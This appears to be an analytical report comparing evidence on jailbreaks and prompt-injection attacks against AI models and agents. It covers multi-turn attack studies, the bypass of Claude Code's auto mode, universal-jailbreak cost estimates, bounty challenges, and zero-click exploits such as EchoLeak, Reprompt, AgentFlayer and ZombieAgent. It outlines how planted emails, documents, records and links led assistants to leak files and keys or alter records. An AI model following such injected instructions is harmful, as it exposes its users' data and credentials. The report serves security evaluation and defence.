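The figures for GPT-6 are less certain. OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections. Cross's figures for indirect injections, taken from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, imply failure rates of 2.87 percent for Sol and 4.20 percent for Luna. If the tests match those for GPT-5.6, Sol's indirect failure rate fell by about a quarter and Luna's rose by more than 40 percent.

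Cross also cites a report by the security company Adversa AI on injections that spread. In simulations, OpenAI's red team found that some injections made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the hostile text into its emails, files and Slack posts. If this worked outside a simulation, an attacker could reach many systems with one input.

### Whether a conversation does more than retrying

Someone talking directly to a chatbot can spread an attack over several turns. *SEMA*, a method for training a model to attack this way, treats multi-turn jailbreaks as the real threat to chatbots and single-message attacks as only a special case.

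*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people who attacked over several turns succeeded far more often than automated attacks that sent a single message. Because the attacks differed both in whether a person ran them and in the number of turns, the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. In 2025, Cisco also found a large gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks on open-weight models.

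In *AutoAdv* (2025), the same automated attacker succeeded 35 percent of the time with a single turn and 86 percent of the time with five. The paper attributes the gain to the attacker steering the conversation gradually and learning from each reply. It also suggests that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards.

*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues instead that retries explain much of the gap. A rough calculation with *AutoAdv*'s figures makes this plausible. If a single message works 35 percent of the time, at least one of five independent messages would work 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.65^5), slightly more often than the five-turn conversations did. Real retries would do less well because requests differ in difficulty, so five attempts would succeed somewhere between 35 and 88 percent of the time. The conversation could therefore have contributed a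 great deal or almost nothing.

*One-Shot is Enough* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that an attack needs several turns. It condensed multi-turn jailbreaks written by people into single messages, which remained effective and often worked better than the originals. This suggests that much of an attack's strength comes from its content. The people who wrote the originals may still have needed a conversation to find that content, but they could then attack the next target with a single input.

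The format can still affect the outcome. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared attacks with identical content, sent as one message or over several turns. Some worked only as a single message and others only as a conversation, so a developer who blocks one form can't assume that the other will fail. Because each prompt ran only once, some of these differences may be due to chance.

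### What a fair comparison must hold equal

*MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a higher success rate can come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or more tries. A fair comparison of conversations with single-message attacks would use the same requests, target model, settings, attacking model and judge for both. It would also allow both the same total number of messages, including those in conversations that the attacker abandoned.

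Suppose two attackers may each send 20 messages. The first sends them separately, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and has a 64 percent chance of at least one break. The second holds four conversations of five turns each, and would need a 23 percent chance of success in each conversation to do equally well. If that chance were only 15 percent, a conversation would still look three times as effective as a single message in a table of success rates per attack, but the second attacker would have only a 48 percent chance of at least one break.

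The judge's mistakes can also inflate the measured success rate of conversations more than that of single prompts. If the judge checks every reply and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, it will report a false success in almost a quarter of harmless five-turn conversations.

The right limit depends on what stops the attacker in practice. If a provider suspends accounts after a few openly harmful requests, gradual escalation could be worthwhile even if it takes more messages, because fewer of them look hostile.

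### Claude Code's auto mode

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have started in auto mode on several plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of approval requests, many of them probably by reflex. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent.

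Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and the results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same. By the rule of three, zero breaks in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a weakness in up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios.

The test could reveal very little about auto mode, because the attacks rarely worked even with it off. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Opus 4.7, an older model. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09 percent of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier still missed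 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Willison (2026) wrote on 8 August that he would like to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), described a targeted attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He asked Claude Code to summarise a website he had prepared, and the agent ran his code. He reports a success rate of 60 to 80 percent and stresses that the sample is small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three out of five runs for the main version of the attack, and three out of five and four out of five for two forms of another version. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent, but even the low end would be a serious weakness in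 a product with a score of zero.

The attack didn't rely on instructions hidden in the website. Each of the agent's steps was a reasonable way to do what the user had asked. The danger came from combining them, and a classifier that reviews one action at a time can easily miss that. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that this is not prompt injection in the classic sense. The commissioned test covered only injections, so its result of zero and Rehberger's result are both valid. Repeating the same 72 scenarios a thousand more times would not have exposed the weakness. A tester would have needed to study the product and design an attack for it, as Rehberger did.

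In a few runs Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and replied that the system was working as intended, according to Хакер's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026). The company described auto mode as a convenience that can't guarantee protection against attacks built from several harmless-looking steps. Its August announcement had also warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Rehberger and Anthropic agree that the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access, but Rehberger thinks Anthropic sent mixed messages by publicising the figure of zero and then treating his attack as out of scope.

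On 1 September Anthropic reduced the range of actions that auto mode approves without asking, though Crosley notes that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that the change would have stopped this attack. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps as well.

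## The time and money needed to break weapons and cyber safeguards

Developers apply some of their strongest safeguards to requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. In mid-2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sent each of 360 such requests ten times to four leading models, without any jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave harmful help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave it on one request, and Grok 4.5 gave it on 15.

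Someone planning an attack with a weapon would have many questions, and breaking the safeguards separately for each one would be slow. A universal attack on the safeguards avoids this. Finding one may take thousands of failed attempts, but it then works on most later requests at the first try. Testers of the best-defended systems therefore measure the search in hours of expert work or in dollars. Nearly all of this time and money goes into preparing an attack rather than delivering it.

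### Four models under the same attacks

Timm and colleagues, working with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, broke down known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 67 building blocks that a program can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The test set had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least four.

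Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the red-teamer's were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. No combination was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and GPT ran with less reasoning in the first round than the other two, which should have made them easier to break.

Expertise made an enormous difference to the number of tries. A random combination had a 6 percent chance of being universal against Grok, compared with 77 percent for one of the red-teamer's. Someone with that experience would need only one or two combinations on average. (The 385 aren't 385 separate weaknesses, because many of them share the same few effective building blocks.)

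For its headline figures, FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. A second method estimates what an attacker would spend, on average, before finding a first universal jailbreak in a particular domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
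| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

The second method gives less weight to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that barely pass the 75 percent mark. The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24 and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, but in the table cyber is the most expensive to break of the four domains in which Grok's safeguards were broken.

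The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound calculated with the rule of three, rather than the amount FAR.AI spent. Since the search found nothing, the researchers are 95 percent confident that finding a universal jailbreak in the same way would cost at least that much on average. An attacker who got lucky or used a better method could spend less. The bound is the same for every unbroken entry, so it doesn't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

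FAR.AI claims in its announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok in every domain. The table contradicts this for biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models. A likely reason is that filters block requests before they reach the models. Google's service blocked at least 97 percent of plain biology requests before Gemini could answer, but none of those about explosives, cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological threats. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's service blocked hardly any plain chemistry requests, yet the search found no universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry.

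The biology result is less certain than it looks, because the automated judge missed a third of the biology successes in a check against human labels. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count as universal. The misses probably aren't that even, because ten jailbreaks passed the 75 percent mark for biology against the older Grok 4.3.

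The test also left out adaptive attacks, which would have cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, but it doesn't appear to have published a second edition by early December 2026, when all four developers had already released newer models.

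### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lets its experts adapt their attacks and measures how long the attacks take. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on the newer one. This is presumably the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours that Davies described in a talk the same month.

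The progress was uneven. Davies reported that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much more robust, as capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies therefore credits the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

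In 2026 the institute broke GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak in less than six hours. FAR.AI tried its 1,500 combinations on the same model in the summer and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the institute's attack by then, and the two teams used different requests. Still, the most likely explanation is that experts who can adapt their attacks find jailbreaks that a large fixed search misses. Experts may also cost less. At $300 an hour, six hours of one expert's time would cost $1,800, about an eighth of FAR.AI's lower bound for the models it couldn't break.

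However, hours are hard to compare between testers. The institute's staff have broken many systems and can reuse what they learned. A newcomer might need weeks to break the same system, or might never manage it.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its safeguards against much larger groups of outsiders. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what content is allowed. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by a prototype of the filters. They could use any jailbreaking technique. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

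If such discoveries come at random but at a steady rate, 3,000 hours without one suggests that attackers like these would find at most about one per 1,000 hours. This estimate covers only jailbreaks that work on all ten questions. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps.

Anthropic then opened a test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, an average of almost 900 each. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, and one of them used a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

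The public group found only one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats, but that was enough to defeat the safeguard within a week. It may have succeeded where the first group failed because it was nearly twice as large and had two fewer questions to cover.

The Decoder reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests and needed 23.7 percent more computing power. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, invited researchers to attack them there.

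A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in 2026. Timm and colleagues cite it as an example of detectors that monitor a model's internal activity, which can be harder to evade than filters that check only text. They add that the current safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are imperfect but have proved much more robust than earlier versions.

### Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests

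Gray Swan publishes success rates instead of costs. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker tests 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and reports the chance of a break within one attempt. These are the results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
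| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan's rates are higher than FAR.AI's rates for plain requests because Gray Swan uses jailbreaks. These jailbreaks don't have to be universal, so a model can occasionally fail this test even if no one has found a universal jailbreak for it.

iAfrica reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards to weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no figures. A rough upper estimate is possible. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards had an independent 2.9 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 36 percent of the time. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figure would be 62 percent. The true figures are probably lower, because some requests are much harder than others.

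### Whether hours of expert work make a system safe

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. Having to spend seven hours of expert work on finding a jailbreak would put off someone who is merely curious, but it is a small part of the effort needed to build a weapon. The work also has to be done only once. If 100 people share the jailbreak, it takes about four minutes of work per person.

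Attackers can also switch to a weaker model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak worked 100 percent of the time across domains on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. An attacker who can get what they need from DeepSeek does not have to spend the hours needed to break Claude. Strong safeguards on one model therefore mainly protect against misuse of abilities that weaker or less guarded models lack.

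Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system for cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The system uses the same four factors as Anthropic's draft scale and gives the most weight to how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do. The time it takes to find a jailbreak mainly indicates how easily others could discover it, so one that is very hard to find could still be serious.

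Account bans make searching for a jailbreak more expensive, but FAR.AI's dollar figures include only the price of queries. If a search takes 1,000 suspicious messages and the provider closes an account after every 20, the attacker needs 50 accounts. If each account costs $10 to set up, that adds $500. A jailbreak that would otherwise cost $58 would then cost $558, almost ten times as much.

A provider can also make later attempts less likely to work. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If failed jailbreaks lead to such a flag, an attacker's chances of success could fall with each attempt, even though the attacker learns from the replies.

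Monitoring can still help after an attacker has found a universal jailbreak. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites OpenAI's finding that developing a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. That gives the defender many chances to detect the attacker. If monitoring has an independent 2 percent chance of catching each harmful conversation, someone who needs 100 conversations has an 87 percent chance of being caught. This helps only if the provider acts on the warning and the attacker can't continue from another account. It also helps less against a cyberattack that needs just one working piece of code.

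Developers can also limit how long a jailbreak works by fixing the weakness behind it. OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, and Anthropic accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums. Sharing a jailbreak therefore means each user spends less time and money on it, but it probably also brings a fix sooner. A small group that keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for much longer.

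Blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak may not stop reworded versions. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they mostly wrote their own versions of the underlying ideas, and many of these still worked on Grok and Gemini. Developers also can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

How much of the time an attacker has a working jailbreak therefore depends on how long it takes to find one and how long it takes to detect and fix it. If finding one takes seven hours and fixing it takes a week, an expert who spends one day a week searching could have a working jailbreak almost all the time. If finding one takes 1,000 hours, an expert searching full time would have one for only about one week in every six months.

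## Company systems and product flaws that one message can exploit

An attacker may want ordinary things from a company's AI system, such as customer records or a refund they aren't owed, rather than help with a weapon. Security firms scan many companies' systems for weaknesses that allow this. Other researchers study one product closely until they find a flaw, and in some cases a single email or click would have been enough to exploit it.

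### Zscaler's scans of company systems

The American security company Zscaler made more than 222,000 attacks on AI systems in at least 25 corporate environments for its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report*, published in January 2026. About 199,000 of the attacks ran without a technical error. Every system had at least one "critical" failure. The median time to the first was 16 minutes, 90 percent of systems failed within 87 minutes, and one failed within a second. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported these as times to a first "major failure", and Zscaler wrote in its press release that 90 percent of systems were "compromised" in under 90 minutes.

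Zscaler doesn't define "critical", and the best clue is the manual for its testing platform. Zscaler (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had bought SPLX, a company that automates attacks on AI systems. The January figures almost certainly come from SPLX's platform, because they use the same five categories and many of the same test names. According to SplxAI's *Probe Overview*, the platform gives each system an overall score from 0 to 100 and labels anything below 30 critical. The score depends on how many attacks succeed, how severe and likely the failures are, and priorities that the customer can change. Zscaler is unlikely to have meant this score, since nobody could calculate a useful one after one second of testing.

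The tests that systems failed most often had little to do with security. The descriptions below draw on Zscaler's report and two pages of the platform's manual, SplxAI's *Business Alignment* and *Safety*.

| Test | Failure rate | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 49% | A prejudiced reply, for instance about race or religion |
| Off topic | 47% | Straying from the system's purpose |
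| Competitor check | 45% | Favouring a rival company or sending customers to it |
| Intentional misuse | 44% | Doing something outside the system's intended role |
| Privacy violation | 33% | Exposing sensitive data |
| Phishing | 30% | Taking part in a harmful scheme |

A shoe shop's bot fails the competitor check if it recommends another shop, but that failure doesn't leak anyone's data. Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that bias and hallucination are safety or capability problems, not security problems. The 33 percent figure for privacy is more worrying if the systems held real data.

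Zscaler also reports security weaknesses in 64 of 95 "pairs" but doesn't explain what a pair is. If each pair is something like one system and one round of testing, then testing found no security weakness in about a third of them. Some of the critical failures may therefore not have involved security.

It is also unclear how Zscaler chose the systems. Presumably they belonged to customers who had agreed to a scan, since Zscaler describes the tests as authorised simulations. According to Zscaler's manual, customers can register a system that is still in development or connect a language model with no product around it, so some of the systems that failed may never have been in public use.

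Zscaler has a commercial interest in the results. It concludes that companies must test their AI systems continuously and protect them while they run, and it sells products for both. Schulhoff notes that most of the industry sells the same two things: automated attacks that find problems and filters that are supposed to stop them.

### How many attacks fit into 16 minutes

Zscaler reports the time to failure but not how quickly the attacks were sent. Customers on its platform set the maximum number of requests their system can handle per minute. At ten requests a minute, a 16-minute scan would send 160, and at 600 a minute it would send 9,600. An attack can also take more than one request. In SplxAI's 2025 manual, one test case may consist of several conversations, each refined based on the one before, so 222,000 attacks could mean many more than 222,000 messages.

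As a rough estimate from the totals, each environment faced almost 8,900 attacks on average if there were 25 environments. If these were spread evenly over three hours, about 800 came in the first 16 minutes. It isn't surprising that every system failed at least once under so many attacks, since a system with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each attack would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of failing at least once in 8,900.

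Critical failures must also have been much rarer than failures in general. If 40 percent of attacks had caused a critical failure, almost every system would have had one within the first ten attacks, which would normally take far less than 16 minutes. If half of the systems took up to 800 attacks to fail critically, the chance per attack was about 1 in 1,150 for a typical system. If the scan ran ten single-message attacks a minute, the chance was about 1 in 230. These estimates assume that Zscaler spread the more dangerous tests throughout the scan instead of running them late.

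A few systems were probably harder to break than the rest. If they had all had the same constant chance of failing each minute, with a median time to failure of 16 minutes, about 98 percent would have failed within 87 minutes, but only 90 percent did. With so few environments, however, the difference could also be luck.

The "very first test" that Zscaler says found a critical vulnerability at 72 percent of companies was probably a whole test run rather than a single message. A run on the platform can include many groups of attacks, each aimed at a different weakness. If 72 percent of systems had failed on the first message, the median time to failure would also have been only a few seconds.

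The strongest evidence that one message can be enough is the system that failed within a second, which leaves time for only one exchange, or a few if the platform sent them in parallel. Zscaler also reports that a single prompt caused a high-severity problem in "several instances" and concludes that risk is present from the first interaction. The first message could succeed, but several successes among 222,000 attacks don't show that it is likely to.

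Zscaler also claims that the simplest attacks are the most effective. It reports that one-shot attacks made systems fail 60 percent of the time, the highest rate of eight strategies, but the comparison has two problems. Zscaler's chart gives a sample size of 135,443 for each strategy, which adds up to more than a million attacks, but only about 199,000 ran without error. The chart also shows a lower rate for one-shot attacks with retries than for those without. Retrying can't reduce an attacker's chance of reaching the same goal, so the two strategies must have been tested on different goals or different systems.

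In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models for Cisco with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The models ranked differently under the two methods, which also exposed different failures. They suggest that single-turn results alone may not be enough to base security decisions on.

### Realistic office tasks in FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, compares models more fairly because every model faces the same kind of work. PromptArmor, which assesses the risks of AI products, started with GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. An automated process adds hostile instructions based on attacks that PromptArmor's researchers have found in the real world. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing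 a system without permission.

VentureBeat reports that, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, PromptArmor found that a planted file could make the agent leak confidential files. The user had to have connected Cowork to the folder containing those files, but nobody had to approve the transfer.

Attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases across the first 21 models. The table compares some of these results with success rates within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan's figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the version of the benchmark that Anthropic used in July, and the others come from the December tracker.

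| Model | FrontierBreach | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 64.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | – |

All 22 published rates match whole numbers of successes out of 210, so there were probably 210 results for each model. The leaderboard is labelled "k=5", which could mean that PromptArmor ran 42 scenarios five times each and counted every run, or that it ran 210 scenarios and counted each as a success if any of five attempts worked.

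If PromptArmor counted every run separately, Claude Opus 5 failed on 10 percent of single attempts. If PromptArmor instead counted whether any of five attempts succeeded, the average rate for one attempt could be as low as 2 percent.

The margins of error also depend on what "k=5" means. PromptArmor gives Opus 5 a margin of ±4.2 percentage points, which is about right for 210 independent results. But five runs of the same scenario are not independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 42 independent results, and the margin would be about ±9 points.

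Small differences between models mean little, even with the published margins. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4 percent is five successes and Argon's 4.3 percent is nine, a difference that luck could explain. Successes fell from 192 with Grok 4.5 to 70 with Grok 4.7, an improvement far too large to be luck.

Opus 5 did five times worse on FrontierBreach than on Gray Swan's benchmark, even though Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts. This result points against Dziemian and colleagues' suspicion that realistic scenarios make agents harder to fool. But the two benchmarks use different attacks and different tasks, and PromptArmor's attacks may simply be better. PromptArmor advertises that its success rates on leading models are the highest of any benchmark, so it had a reason to choose attacks that work. It also called FrontierBreach the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Weeks later,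 Gray Swan's tracker reported successful attacks on the same model.

FrontierBreach measures how easily an attacker can manipulate a model in a simulated workplace. A real company might give its agent fewer permissions or add filters, and either could lower the rates. All the models ran at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they reason. The tasks in this version come from a single collection, so they may not resemble a particular company's work.

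### EchoLeak, Reprompt and AgentFlayer

Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the developer privately and publish the details after it has been fixed. In January 2025, the security research team Aim Labs reported a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes it as a zero-click flaw, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

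Copilot looks for relevant material before it answers a question, which can include an email from a stranger. The instructions in Aim Labs' email could make Copilot leak anything else in its context. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack didn't depend on any specific user behaviour. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and customers didn't need to do anything to be protected.

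The attack needed only one email, but Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email had to get past several defences, including a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a feature that removes links. Aim Labs told Microsoft about several ways to exploit the flaw, so its researchers must have done a lot of work before they had an email that could succeed.

In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that the victim only had to click a genuine Microsoft link. The link contained an instruction that Copilot carried out when the page opened. Copilot then contacted the attacker's server for further instructions, and could keep doing so after the victim closed the chat.

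Reprompt required only one click from the victim, but it is not a single-shot attack by the definitions used here, because Copilot then received as many hostile inputs as the attacker wanted to send. The attacker's server could tailor each request to the previous answers, for example by learning the victim's industry and then asking for more sensitive details. Copilot's protection against data leaks applied only to the first request. A security team that inspected the link would have seen how the attack began but not what the attacker asked for later.

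AgentFlayer is a set of attacks that the security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists six affected products, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for sales staff. For the Salesforce attack, Zenity's researchers planted records in a company's customer database through a form on its website. When a salesperson asked the assistant for the latest cases, it read the planted records and changed every customer's email address. Messages to those customers would then have gone through the attacker's servers.

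Two other attacks targeted secret keys, which programs use to log in to other services. One used a ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking software work, to run code in the coding assistant Cursor. The other hid text in a shared Google document. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, ChatGPT instead searched the user's files for keys and sent them to an outside server.

| Attack | What the attacker delivered | What the user did | What the victim could lose | Known criminal use | Fix |
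|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | One email | Nothing beyond normal use of Copilot | Anything Copilot had retrieved | No evidence of any | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | One link, then instructions from a server | Clicked once | Personal details and information about files | None reported | Fixed by January 2026 |
| AgentFlayer: Salesforce Einstein | Planted customer records | Asked for the latest cases | Control of messages to customers | None reported | 11 July 2025 |
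| AgentFlayer: Cursor with Jira | One ticket | Nothing | Secret keys and passwords | None reported | No date reported |
| AgentFlayer: ChatGPT with Google Drive | One shared document | Asked for a meeting summary | Secret keys | None reported | No date reported |

The evidence that criminals didn't use these flaws is thin. For EchoLeak it comes from a news story reprinted in RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, which says that there was no evidence of malicious use. The Hacker News and The Decoder describe Reprompt and AgentFlayer as researchers' work and mention no criminal use. But attacks like these are designed to go unnoticed, so some could have happened without anyone reporting them. (Criminals have planted injections of their own elsewhere.)

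### Why one input can be enough

EchoLeak was possible because Copilot could access private data, read material that strangers could write, and send information out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says researchers had already found similar flaws in a dozen products.

Each kind of access is useful in normal work. A salesperson's assistant needs to read email from outside the company, and almost any assistant needs to see the company's files. The danger comes from combining all three kinds of access. Even a web address can carry stolen data out, if the system puts the data in the address and then contacts the attacker's site.

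An attacker can put a whole multi-step plan in one message and leave an agent to carry it out, whereas an attacker who wants a chatbot's help usually has to read each answer and decide what to ask next. The victim's own question triggers the attack, and the agent then searches files or changes records with the victim's permissions.

The Salesforce attack shows that an agent can cause a data leak without sending the data itself. The agent only changed customers' addresses, and the company's staff would have leaked the information later by writing to those customers as usual. A company that looked only for suspicious outgoing data would therefore have missed the start of the attack.

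One input can also have a lasting effect. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that could store hostile instructions in the assistant's memory. The assistant might follow them later, during an unrelated task.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, distinguishes between soft boundaries, such as safety training and filters, which make an attack less likely to work, and hard boundaries, which are technical limits that make an action impossible. Its example of a hard boundary is preventing an AI browser from opening files on the user's computer. If the block has no gaps, the browser can't leak those files through that route, however the attacker words the request.

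An attacker who keeps trying will probably get past a filter that misses 1 percent of attacks. If a hard boundary closes a route completely, more attempts through that route are useless, and the attacker has to find another one. ZombieAgent could get data out of ChatGPT one character at a time using web addresses prepared in advance, so a rule that only stopped the model from writing new addresses wouldn't have prevented it.

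Hard boundaries also make products less useful, and Zenity complains that competition often leads developers to relax them. Asking users to approve risky actions is a compromise, but it depends on users knowing what they are approving. The Hacker News describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which exploited users' trust in confirmation prompts to get them to approve harmful code in Claude Code and in Microsoft's Copilot Chat for programmers.

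### How much preparation a single email can hide

None of these accounts gives the number of drafts that failed before the attack worked. That number depends partly on what the attacker can learn from each failure. Suppose a product has two safeguards, and a random draft has a 1 in 200 chance of getting past each one. If the attacker can see only whether the whole attack worked, they would need about 40,000 tries on average to get past both. If they can test each safeguard separately and then combine the drafts that worked, they would need about 400.

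A product that reveals which safeguard stopped an attack could therefore save the attacker a lot of work. But a legitimate customer may need the same information to find out why the system blocked an ordinary email. The provider could give the details to trusted administrators and show everyone else a general error message, although an attacker with an administrator's account would still see the details.

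The accounts also don't report how often the finished attacks worked. An email that works nine times out of ten is much more dangerous than one that works once in ten, but either could produce a convincing demonstration. Rehberger did report counts for his attack on Claude Code's auto mode, and although they were small, they give a rough idea of how often it worked.

The Decoder mentions a hacking contest in which someone persuaded a chatbot to transfer $47,000 with a single prompt. Counting only that prompt leaves out the messages that failed, including those from other entrants.

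The number of published flaws does not show how common such flaws are, because researchers seldom list the products they failed to break. Suppose researchers find a flaw that one message can exploit in each of 12 products. The public would see the same 12 reports whether the researchers had examined 15 products or 1,000. A product with no published flaws may also have had less attention from researchers.

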